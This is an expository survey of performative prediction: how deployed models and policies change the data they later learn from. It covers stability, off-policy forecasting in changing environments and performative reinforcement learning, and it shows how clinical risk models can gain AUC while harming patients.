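The proof uses no-regret algorithms, which update a model after every round. Regret is the total loss over T rounds minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps the average regret, Regret(T)/T, close to zero in the long run for any sequence of data, including one that depends on the algorithm's choices. Suppose the developer runs such an algorithm, deploys each version in turn, and then mixes all T versions in equal shares. The records from the T rounds are a sample of the data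 that this mixture produces. Low regret means that no single model would have done much better on those records, which is almost the definition of a stable mixture. The rest of the proof shows that the random variation in each round's sample averages out. For ordinary gradient descent with a convex loss, the mixture's gap from perfect stability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

In the school example, the school only needs to retrain on all past data instead of just the latest round. The predictions then run 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. If the school uses a mixture of these predictions, it helps about half the students, and that half graduates. The best single prediction for such a population is 1/2, so the school gains nothing from retraining.

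It could still serve its students much better. Predicting 49% for everyone would raise the squared error only from about 0.25 to 0.26, and all of them would get help and graduate. The loss in this example measures only prediction error, not whether students graduate. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions can have the highest possible performative risk, and they leave open when stability and optimality coincide.

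Their first method may also need too many deployments. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) gives a method for convex losses whose number of deployments grows roughly like d log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the permitted shortfall from stability. Reducing τ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the logarithm. But because of the factor d, a model with ten parameters might need several dozen deployments, and the guarantee is of no practical use for a model with a million.

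The same paper shows that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. This includes the case εβ/γ = 1, which the earlier proofs did not cover.

### Learning from past predictions

The general framework lets a model change anything about the data, including who applies for a loan and what they put on the form. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies a narrower case in which a prediction can affect a person's outcome but not their features. For example, a warning about a student can change whether the student graduates but not last year's test scores. The chance of a good outcome is then a fixed function p(x, ŷ) of the features x and the prediction ŷ.

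This turns the prediction into an action, as in off-policy evaluation. Suppose a school labels each student "at risk" or "on track", and only students labeled "at risk" get extra help. One student has a 90% chance of graduating if labeled "at risk" and a 70% chance if labeled "on track". If the school wants its labels to be accurate, it should choose "on track", which would be right 70% of the time, over "at risk", which would be right 10% of the time. If it wants the student to graduate, it should choose "at risk". An estimate of p(x, ŷ) is enough to make either decision. Kim and Perdomo show how to use data with randomly assigned labels to learn a single model that supports near-optimal decisions for many such goals.

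Most historical data come from a model that always gives the same prediction to people with the same features. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when an analyst can still learn the effect of predictions from such data. They train a second model that takes the features and the old prediction as inputs, then feed it the predictions of a proposed new model.

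In general, a log collected under one model does not determine what outcomes a new model would produce. Suppose the true outcome is 0.6x + 0.4ŷ, and the old model always predicted ŷ = x. Three formulas fit the log perfectly: 0.6x + 0.4ŷ, x alone, and ŷ alone. If a new model halves every prediction, the three formulas give outcomes of 0.8x, x and 0.5x. More data of the same kind would not help choose between them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which the log does determine the outcomes under a new model.

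The most dependable way to estimate how predictions affect outcomes is to use randomness in the old model's predictions. If that model sometimes gave different predictions to people with the same features, the analyst can compare their outcomes. This is the overlap condition again, so the analyst can evaluate a new model only if the old one might have made the same predictions for the same people. To meet this condition, a lender would have to set some interest rates at random, which regulation generally prevents.

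An analyst can also use the log to estimate the effect of predictions if the old model was more complicated than the direct link between features and outcomes. Suppose the old model predicted x + x², and the outcome in the log is x + 0.4x². An analyst who knows that the direct link is a straight line can attribute the curve to the predictions and recover their effect, 0.4. But if the direct link might also be curved, the analyst can't separate the two effects using the log alone.

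Finally, the old model may have sorted people into categories. If outcomes otherwise vary smoothly with the features, a jump in outcomes at the boundary between two categories must come from the prediction, as with the Wisconsin students. Applying the result to people far from the boundary also requires assuming that the prediction has the same effect on everyone.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census records of income, with simulated effects of the predictions. When the old model was deterministic and linear, the second model learned to copy the old predictions and did worse than a model that ignored them. When they added noise to the old predictions, made the old model more complex, or rounded its output, the second model did as well as one trained directly on data from the new deployment. With 5,000 records, the second model's errors grew as the new model moved further from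 the old one. They therefore advise developers to record every prediction and to update models in small steps. The simulated effects were built to fit the method's assumptions, so the test cannot show how often real effects fit them.

If each prediction adds α times its value to the outcome, a model that ignores this effect but fits the old data perfectly has an extra squared error, once deployed, of α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. With α = 0.5 and predictions that typically differ by 0.2, the extra error is 0.01.

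The approach also assumes that a prediction affects only the person it is about. The navigation app that sends thousands of drivers down the same road violates this assumption, because the effect on one driver depends on what the app tells the others. The people in the log may also be unrepresentative. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose existing and potential users both react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted and everybody else does the opposite, so the app looks accurate on its own data but is wrong about everyone outside it.

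### Populations that respond slowly

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, object that real populations also depend on their history. For example, loan applicants who adapt to a new scoring rule start from the finances they already have, and some groups hear about the rule later than others.

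Brown and colleagues replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution from the current one and the deployed model. In one of their examples a fixed share δ of the population catches up in each period:

d_t = (1 − δ) d_{t−1} + δ D(θ_t),

where d_t is the distribution of the data in period t.

A slow response can make a better model look worse at first. Suppose the stable model for the coin has been in use for a long time, with a loss of 0.179, and the developer switches to the optimal one. If δ is 0.25, the optimal model's loss is 0.190 in the first period and stays above 0.179 until the fourth. It eventually falls to 0.170, but a developer who judged the change after one period would reverse it.

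Memory can also prevent retraining from converging. In another example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current outcome and θ is the latest prediction. Retraining would converge for any ε below 1 without the term εd, but the term lowers that limit to 0.5 because the effects of earlier predictions accumulate. At ε = 0.6, each change in the model is 1.2 times as large as the one before.

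In the stateful setting, the counterpart of a stable model is a stable pair of a distribution and a model. The distribution no longer changes while the model is in use, and the model is the best one for that distribution. One can reach such a pair by leaving each model in place until the distribution stops changing and only then retraining. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining in every period also works if the data respond weakly enough to the model. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Zou and Ying, 2021) uses the same framework to look for optimal models instead of stable ones. Policies that act over many steps raise a similar problem, since their actions affect the situations they face later.

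In these models, past deployments still cause every change in the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) also lets the data drift for outside reasons, such as a recession that raises defaults under any lending model. The best model to deploy then changes over time, so the paper compares the developer's choices with a benchmark that changes too.

Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend arbitrarily on the whole history of deployments. A no-regret algorithm then produces a sequence of models whose average loss is about as low as that of any fixed model on the same data. This guarantee is weak because it ignores how the data would have differed if the developer had used that fixed model from the start. A company could meet this standard even if its models made the population harder to predict every year, because the fixed model would be evaluated on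 the same data.

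## Can past results forecast a policy's future when its actions change the environment?

Suppose a robot does one task a day, either walking or running. Walking earns a reward of 8, and running earns 10 because the robot finishes sooner. But running wears out the motors, which lowers later rewards for both walking and running. Chandak and colleagues use this robot to show how a policy can damage its own future results. They don't specify the rate of wear, so the 5% loss per day of running in the table is only an illustration.

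| Day | Reward if the robot runs every day | Reward for walking that day on the same worn motors | Reward if the robot walks every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Total over 20 days | 128 | | 160 |

On any given day, the robot earns more by running than by walking, however worn its motors are. Yet if it runs every day, it earns less than 8 a day from the sixth day on, and about 128 over 20 days, compared with 160 if it walks every day. Even a randomised trial would wrongly favour running if it compared only same-day rewards.

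Chandak and colleagues call the wear from running an active change and corrosion a passive one. Many real settings have both. A method designed for passive change can track the robot's decline, but it treats that decline as something that would have happened anyway. It therefore recommends running every day, which speeds up the decline.

Treating the robot's whole life as a single long episode instead would leave only one episode in the log. The usual methods for a single episode assume that the policy can return to every situation. This assumption fails because worn motors do not recover and a health service cannot go back to an earlier decade.

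### Correcting for what caused each change

Chandak and colleagues propose OPEN, a method that forecasts how a target policy would perform over the next several episodes. Suppose the logging policy ran the robot on a random 20% of days, and the target policy would run it on 80%. With new motors, the target policy would earn 9.6 a day on average. Performance falls by about 1% a day under the logging policy but would fall by 4% a day under the target policy.

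OPEN first uses importance weights to estimate how the target policy would have performed in each past episode. In this example, a running day gets a weight of 4 and a walking day a weight of 0.25. The estimates are noisy but trend downward by about 1% a day.

Extending that series would be a mistake, because a policy that mostly walked caused the slow decline. Over 20 days, the total reward is about 18 times the first day's reward if performance falls by 1% a day, but only about 14 times if it falls by 4% a day. In the second case, extending the series would overestimate the total by about 30%.

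The second step therefore applies the weights again, this time to the changes between episodes. A change that followed a running day counts four times, and one that followed a walking day counts a quarter. The average ratio between one day's performance and the previous day's is then

0.2 × 4 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.96,

which is the correct 4% decline. In general, let J_i be the target policy's true performance in episode i, Ĵ_i the weighted estimate of it, and ρ_i the importance weight of all the actions in that episode. Then

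E_π[J_{i+1} | J_i] = E_μ[ρ_i Ĵ_{i+1} | J_i],

where π is the target policy and μ the logging policy. Ĵ_{i+1} corrects for the actions in episode i+1, and ρ_i corrects for the actions that led to it.

The third step fits a rule for predicting each episode's performance from the previous one, then applies it repeatedly to forecast later episodes. Ordinary regression works badly here because the inputs are noisy estimates. For a rule of the form J_{i+1} = θJ_i, the regression divides by the sum of the squared estimates, and the squared errors add up instead of cancelling. If the errors are as large as the performance and unrelated to the errors in the next episode's estimate, the fitted θ is about half its true value. If the true θ is near 1, the robot would lose about half its performance every day in the forecast.

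OPEN avoids this with an instrumental variable, a quantity that is correlated with the input but not with the input's error. The estimate from the episode before can serve as one, which gives

θ̂ = Σ_i Ĵ_{i−1} ρ_i Ĵ_{i+1} / Σ_i Ĵ_{i−1} Ĵ_i.

No estimate is multiplied by itself, so the errors average out. Chandak and colleagues prove that θ̂ converges to the true value when the relationship is linear. In practice, they predict from several hundred past episodes instead of one, and normalise the weights to reduce the variance.

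Forecasting is simpler when the log comes from the policy being evaluated. All the weights are then 1, and the evaluator doesn't need to separate active changes from passive ones, because the log already shows how the environment changes under that policy. If a robot has run every day and its reward has fallen by 5% a day, extending the trend gives the right forecast for running, but the log cannot show that walking would have preserved the motors.

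### When the trend can mislead

OPEN assumes higher-order stationarity, which means that the environment may change, but the way it changes must stay the same. The target policy's past performance must also be enough to predict how running any given policy would affect the target policy's next result. The robot meets this condition because each day of running lowers performance by 5%, however worn the motors are. If performance rises and falls in a regular cycle, two past values may be enough, but one isn't, because it doesn't show whether performance is rising or falling.

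If a motor wears internally without slowing down until it breaks, no method that looks only at past performance could predict the failure. The motor's log shows steady performance up to the day it breaks, so someone would have to measure the wear directly.

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on four simulated problems:

- the robot;
- a car whose engine loses power the faster it is driven;
- insulin dosing for a patient whose body alternates between two conditions;
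- the dispatch of four air ambulances across 34 zones, where demand fluctuates and heavily used ambulances become slower.

Each trial used 2,000 logged episodes to forecast average performance over the next 200, with 30 trials for each speed of change. The forecasts were compared with average performance across 30 simulated futures.

Self-normalised weighting, which ignores change, worked well when the environment was fixed, but its bias grew as the environment changed faster. A method designed for passive change did better, and OPEN generally did better still. OPEN was more accurate even on insulin dosing, where all the change was passive, apparently because the other method fits wave-shaped curves that extrapolate poorly. The insulin test is also more convincing than the robot test, because the simulator's equations do not make performance follow a simple trend, whereas the robot's steady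 wear suits OPEN.

OPEN's forecasts sometimes had high variance when the environment changed quickly. The method also gives a single number without a confidence interval, and Chandak and colleagues write that using it unmodified where safety is critical "would be irresponsible". An analyst may have to choose between a method that gives intervals but assumes a fixed environment and one that allows for change but gives no intervals.

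### Retraining in an environment that responds

OPEN forecasts the results of one given policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies what happens when a developer keeps improving the policy and the environment responds each time. In its framework, deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π), whose rewards and transitions (the probabilities of moving from one situation to another after each action) can both depend on π. Performative stability and optimality mean the same as they do for predictors, except that the developer compares policies by their value instead of models by their loss.

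Their example has one situation and two actions, a and b. When the policy picks a with probability θ, a earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and b earns 0.5 + 0.2θ (the numbers are illustrative). Always picking b earns 0.5 and is stable, because a would also earn 0.5 in that environment. The optimal policy picks a with probability 0.25 and earns 0.525. In its log, a earns 0.45 and b earns 0.55, so a developer might expect to earn 0.55 by always picking b, but would earn only 0.5 after the switch.

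Repeated retraining makes exactly this kind of switch in every round. Mandal and colleagues prove that this converges to a stable policy if the developer maximises a regularised objective,

Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ_{s,a} d(s, a)².

Here d(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in situation s, with a visit k steps ahead counting γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The second term penalises policies that concentrate on a few situations and actions. The proof requires

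λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of situations, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to a change in d.

This condition is very demanding. With two situations, two actions, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, λ must exceed about 40,000. If no single reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10 while the penalty is at least 500,000, so the penalty would determine the policy almost entirely. In practice, retraining can settle under much weaker regularisation. In Mandal and colleagues' simulations, where one agent steers across a grid and others can override its moves, λ = 1 was enough unless the other agents responded too sharply to small changes in the first agent's policy.

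With real data, the developer sees the new environment only through the deployed policy's episodes, so choosing the next policy is again an off-policy problem. Mandal and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee requires a limit on how much more often the best policy would visit any situation-action pair than the deployed policy does.

### Environments that respond gradually

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends Brown and colleagues' model, in which populations respond slowly, to policies. If a website's users move 15% of the remaining distance towards their eventual behaviour in each round, they have moved only 39% of the way after three rounds. Retraining at that point fits a policy to an environment that is still changing.

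The paper compares three retraining schedules. The developer can retrain after every round, or keep each policy in place for several rounds and retrain only on data from the last round. The third option, mixed delayed retraining, also waits several rounds but uses data from all of them, with more from the later ones. With three rounds and a growth factor of 1.1, the rounds supply about 30%, 33% and 37% of the data. Older data are slightly out of date, but using them reduces the number of episodes needed from each round. This helps most when the environment changes little between rounds.

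In Rank and colleagues' simulations, the mixed method settled fastest, based on the distance between each policy's visits and the average visits of the last ten policies in the same run. This distance doesn't measure how much reward the method earned.

The theory also assumes that keeping one policy in place long enough leads to the same environment, whatever came before. The robot breaks this assumption because wear is permanent. If it runs for a month and then switches to walking, it never earns the 8 a day that a robot with new motors would earn by walking.

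### Looking for the optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims at the optimal policy instead of a stable one. It tests small variations of the current policy, each in the environment that the variation itself produces. It picks random directions u_i in which to change the action probabilities and estimates the slope of the value as

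ĝ = (D / 2Nδ) Σ_i [V(π + δu_i) − V(π − δu_i)] u_i,

where V is a policy's value in its own environment, N the number of directions, δ the size of the change, and D the number of probabilities that can vary freely. The algorithm then moves the policy in the direction that raises the value.

In the example with actions *a* and *b*, suppose the current policy picks *a* 10% of the time. In its log, *b* earns 0.52 and *a* earns 0.48, which suggests picking *a* less often. But deploying policies that pick *a* 5% and 15% of the time gives values of 0.509 and 0.521, which correctly suggests picking *a* more often.

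Gathering this information takes many deployments. The number of policy evaluations the guarantee requires grows roughly with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many. The guarantee also requires the environment to respond smoothly, every situation to come up often enough, and the regularisation to be strong compared with the environment's response. It applies to the regularised value, although in the paper's simulation the method also earned more unregularised reward than repeated retraining. A second method from 2025, by Debabrota Basu and other researchers, also aims for optimal policies and relies on regularity conditions.

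### Local and global stability

Farina and Perdomo showed that a random mixture of predictive models can be stable no matter how the population responds. Mandal's *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) showed that this result carries over to policies only in a weaker form.

The difference comes from how one compares two policies over many steps. Let g(s) be the gain from letting a new policy π′ choose one action in situation s and then returning to the current policy π. In a fixed environment M, a standard identity gives

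V_M(π′) − V_M(π) = [1 / (1 − γ)] Σ_s d_{π′}(s) g(s),

where d_{π′}(s) is the discounted share of time that the new policy would spend in situation s. A mixture is globally stable if no π′ has a positive gain by this formula, averaged over the environments that the mixture produces. It is locally stable if no π′ has a positive average gain when d_π(s), the deployed policy's own share of time in s, replaces d_{π′}(s).

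Mandal proves that a simple algorithm reaches approximate local stability in any environment, even one that jumps abruptly. In each situation it shifts probability towards the actions with higher values, with larger shifts in situations that the current policy visits more often. The algorithm's gap from local stability is at most

[1 / (1 − γ)²] × √(S ln A / 2T),

where A is the number of actions and T the number of deployments. With ten situations, two actions and γ = 0.9, this guarantees a gap of 1 or less after about 35,000 deployments, on a scale where values run from 0 to 10.

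No algorithm can guarantee global stability in the same way. Mandal's counterexample is a "survival chain", in which the policy must get through a series of stages to earn anything. Suppose there are ten stages, each with a left door and a right door. In environment L, the left door is always safe and the right door is safe 80% of the time. In environment R, the doors are reversed. The deployed policy always faces the environment in which it is less likely to survive.

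Consider an equal mixture of two policies that both choose almost evenly between the doors. One slightly favours the left door and so produces environment R, and the other slightly favours the right door and produces L. Each survives a stage about 90% of the time and all ten about 35% of the time. Always choosing left at a single stage would be safe 100% of the time in L and 80% in R, which averages 90%, about the same as the mixture. Local stability therefore holds almost exactly, and the small discrepancy shrinks to zero as the two policies approach an even choice.

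A policy that goes left at every stage always survives in L and survives 11% of the time in R, or about 55% on average, which is better than the mixture. The local test does not detect this improvement because it weights each stage by how often the deployed policies reach it. They reach stage ten about 39% of the time in both environments, so the benefit of going left there in L cancels the harm in R. A policy that always goes left would reach stage ten every time in L but only 13% of the time in R, so these weights are wrong for judging it.

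Changing the mixture does not solve the problem. In either environment, one of the two policies "always left" and "always right" survives every time and the other survives 11% of the time, so their average survival rate is 55%. No deployed policy can survive more than 35% of the time, because deploying it produces whichever environment is worse for it. So for any mixture, at least one of these two policies has a survival rate at least 20 percentage points higher in the environments that the mixture produces.

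Even though global stability fails, the almost even mixture is already about as good as any policy can be after deployment. If the developer deployed "always left", the environment would become R and the survival rate would fall to 11%. The forecast of 55% is wrong because it changes the policy but keeps the old environments fixed.

### How much the transitions can change

Global stability is approximately achievable if deployment can change the transitions only slightly. Mandal assumes that, for every situation and action, the probabilities of the next situation stay within a total distance ε_P of some fixed reference. They may change abruptly within that range, and the rewards may respond in any way. A version of the algorithm without the visit weights then reduces the gap from global stability to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³ in the long run. If the transitions never change, this bound is zero,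 because the new policy then visits each situation as often in one environment as in any other.

The limit is useful only when ε_P is very small. With γ = 0.9 it equals 900ε_P, and since values cannot exceed 10, it is uninformative once ε_P is above about 0.011.

In the survival chain, a developer who knows both environments perfectly may still be unable to find a globally stable mixture. Mandal's second example shows a separate problem, which is that the log rarely contains some actions. Suppose there are 100 actions, and 99 of them succeed half the time. The remaining "special" action succeeds 55% of the time if the policy picks it less than half the time, and 45% otherwise. Nobody knows in advance which action is special. Mandal proves that with about 400 episodes or fewer, any algorithm has an expected gap in success rate of at least 1.25 percentage points for some choice of the special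 action.

Mandal describes this kind of gap as unavoidable, but the theorem applies only when data are limited. A developer with enough data to identify the special action could alternate between picking it slightly less and slightly more than half the time. The action would then succeed 50% of the time on average, like the others, and the gap would almost disappear, whereas more data would not help in the survival chain.

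## Why can a prediction model score better after deployment while its decisions do harm?

In medicine, a prediction model often comes with a rule for acting on it, such as "treat every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%". The model and the rule together form a policy, which changes the outcomes the hospital later uses to check the predictions. As a result, the predictions can become more accurate while patients do worse.

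The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model scores a random patient who had the predicted outcome above a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it does not measure calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

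### A forecast that makes itself true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients it was helping.

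Suppose the two groups are equally large and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours. The survival rates below are illustrative.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 55% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Suppose each group has 100 patients. When everyone is treated, 110 survive and 90 die, giving 9,900 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The model ranks the survivor higher in 60 × 50 = 3,000 pairs and ties in 4,900. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (3,000 + 2,450) / 9,900, or 0.55. After the change, 80 survive and 120 die, and the AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71. The extra deaths raise the AUC because they all occur in the group the model already ranked lower.

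Retraining does not help, because a retrained model would forecast 60% and 20%, the centre would make the same treatment decisions, and the next patients' outcomes would match the forecasts. The retrained model is therefore performatively stable. It also looks better on average squared error, at 0.20 compared with 0.245 for the original model when everyone was treated.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital refuses ECMO and the patient dies. The next model is trained on such deaths and predicts 0%. If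 ECMO technology had improved, the hospital would not find out that it could save these patients.

A record of deaths does not show whether the predictions caused them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the record looks the same whether or not the treatment would have worked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and using cases where doctors treated the patient despite a poor forecast. Those cases are useful, but the doctors may have had reasons for hope that they did not record.

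### A warning that prevents what it predicts

Conversely, a useful warning system can score worse after deployment because doctors act on its warnings. Suppose half of a ward's patients have a 40% risk of septic shock and the other half have a 10% risk. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. Doctors then treat everyone in the high-risk group, which reduces that group's rate of shock to 15%. This halves the overall rate, from 25% to 12.5%, but the model's AUC falls to 0.56. If treatment reduced the high-risk group's rate to 5%, the AUC would be 0.41, which is worse than random guessing.

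The model would also seem badly calibrated, because it predicts a 40% risk of shock for patients of whom only 15% go into shock. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that this can make doctors lose trust in a model even though it is preventing harm. A hospital might withdraw it for poor performance.

Ordinary retraining, which preserves the harmful policy in the other example, could undo the benefit in this one. The new model would learn risks of 15% and 10%. If the alarm's threshold were 20%, it would never sound, and the high-risk group's rate would return to 40%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) simulate this sequence in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*. A first model prevents most bad outcomes, and a second, trained on the resulting data, underestimates the risk and lets many of them return. They recommend predicting the risk under a baseline policy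 that doesn't use the system.

### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. Their main theorem is that some models are both. It assumes that:

- a single yes-or-no feature divides the patients into two groups, and the treatment and outcome are also yes or no;
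- the hospital previously treated everyone or no one;
- it now treats only the group for which the model predicts the higher probability of the outcome;
- the share of patients in each group does not change.

Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so the other group's outcomes stay the same. The AUC rises if the changed group's outcomes move further from the other group's in the direction the model predicted. We can therefore tell whether the changed group did better or worse if we know which group it was and whether the AUC rose.

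| Who is treated under the model | Everyone was treated before | No one was treated before |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best predicted outcomes | A rise in AUC means harm | A rise in AUC means benefit |
| Patients with the highest predicted risk | A rise in AUC means benefit | A rise in AUC means harm |

A fall in AUC means the opposite in each case. The radiotherapy example belongs in the top left cell, and the septic shock warning, whose AUC fell, belongs in the bottom right.

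The theory implies that if a hospital reserves an effective treatment for patients with good prospects, and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, the AUC cannot fall, whether or not the model was accurate on past data. An alarm triggered by a drop in AUC would therefore not go off, however many patients died for lack of treatment. In the paper's numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects.

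Calibration is more informative here. In the radiotherapy example, the original model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and the centre observes 20%, which shows that something has changed. But the septic shock model also loses its calibration, so a loss of calibration alone doesn't distinguish harm from benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed any group's outcomes. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or it had no effect.

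They criticise American and European drug regulators for monitoring guidance that focuses on predictive performance. They would rather have hospitals track treatments and patient outcomes, although a simple before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes in care. They argue that the best evidence comes from randomly giving some caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They recommend the table only for judging models that hospitals have already deployed without proper evaluation. Its assumptions are narrow, since most models use many features and most hospitals already treat some patients and not others.

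### Monitoring accuracy when doctors act on the predictions

Hospitals still need to know if a model's risk estimates are out of date, because a warning system with wrong estimates sends treatment to the wrong people. The relevant risk for such a system is usually a patient's risk without the extra treatment. An obvious check is to compare predictions with outcomes only for patients who did not get that treatment.

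This is the selective labels problem again, because untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks. Suppose the septic shock model is still perfectly accurate, and doctors treat 10% of the low-risk patients and 80% of the high-risk ones. Among the untreated, the AUC is about 0.67 instead of 0.70. If doctors come to trust the model more and treat 98% of the high-risk patients, the AUC falls to about 0.53. A hospital tracking this AUC would think the model was failing when only the doctors' behaviour had changed.

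Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose monitoring conditional performance instead, meaning how often the outcome occurs among untreated patients with a given prediction. In the example, 40% of the untreated high-risk patients go into shock whether doctors treat 80% or 98% of that group. The method works under either of two conditions:

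- Among patients with the same prediction, the choice of treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it. If doctors also use other recorded information, the comparison can take that into account.
- Doctors use information that is not in the records, but it distorts the untreated patients' outcomes by the same amount throughout. If doctors always pick out the sickest, the untreated high-risk patients might have a rate of 30% instead of 40%. A later rise to 35% would still reveal a real increase of five points.

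To detect a change, Feng and colleagues use a control chart based on a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In a simplified version, the chart's value after patient t is

C(t) = max_k | Σ_{i=k}^{t} (y_i − p_i) |,

where y_i is 1 if untreated patient i had the outcome and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability expected if nothing has changed. The maximum over k allows for a change that began at any earlier patient. If patients with an expected risk of 40% now have a true risk of 50%, each adds 0.1 to the sum on average. After 400 such patients the sum is about 40, while chance variation is only about 10. The chart raises an alarm when C(t) passes a limit, which the method sets by simulating outcomes without any change, so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate.

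The chart cannot detect problems among patients who are nearly all treated. In the paper's simulations, heavy reliance on the model substantially delayed detection when risks had changed most among high-risk patients. Detection was also worse when doctors began relying more on unrecorded information just as the model deteriorated.

Feng and colleagues tried the chart on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea after anaesthesia. They stopped updating the model in May 2019 and started monitoring that December. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. They suggest that the pandemic had changed both the patients and their care. A version retrained after every ten patients raised no alarm, but monitoring of that version started only in October 2020, after the apparent change, so the comparison favours retraining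 less than it seems to.

### Adjusting for treatment

Inverse propensity weighting is another option, but it requires overlap, which many hospitals lack because they assign care by a fixed cutoff. Even where doctors have discretion, a more accurate model makes overlap less likely because doctors have more reason to follow its predictions.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare several monitoring procedures on a simulated model for hospital readmission. Doctors see the predicted risk and decide whether to book a follow-up. A naive procedure, which ignores how predictions affect these decisions, was the fastest to raise an alarm when risks changed for all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. It was fastest partly because deployment had already lowered its measure of accuracy.

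The most powerful procedure checked whether predicted risks were more extreme than the actual rates in any of several groups. It needs no propensities, but it assumes the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. A small miscalibrated group can also trigger an alarm, so the alarm may be hard to interpret.

Randomly assigning the follow-up appointments sped up detection only in some simulations. It gave more patients an appointment, which helped when the change affected patients with appointments. When the change affected patients without appointments, randomisation slowed detection because there were fewer of them to observe.

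### Getting more from a trial

If a hospital has randomly assigned an intervention, the control group gives an unbiased estimate of how well a model predicts outcomes without the intervention. But this estimate ignores everyone in the treatment group. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, November 2025) proposes a way to use both groups.

Averaging the two groups' AUCs can select the wrong model. If an intervention works well on the patients a model ranks highest, it prevents many of the events the model correctly predicted, which lowers the model's AUC in the treatment group. Another model that gives its highest scores to patients the intervention can't help doesn't lose AUC in this way. Chen and colleagues show that averaging selects the wrong model when this unfair advantage is larger than the selected model's lead in average AUC.

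Nuisance parameter weighting uses two ways to reconstruct what the treatment group would have looked like without the intervention, and averages the resulting AUCs.

1. It uses the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk without the intervention. A patient with a 40% risk then counts as 0.4 of a patient with the event and 0.6 of a patient without it.
2. It starts from the treated patient's actual outcome and subtracts the estimated effect of the intervention. If the intervention lowers a patient's risk from 40% to 30%, the effect is −0.1. The patient counts as 1.1 events if the event happened and 0.1 if it did not, which averages 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.4, the risk without the intervention.

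The final estimate is the average of this AUC and the control group's, weighted by group size. It is unbiased only if the estimated risks and effects are also unbiased.

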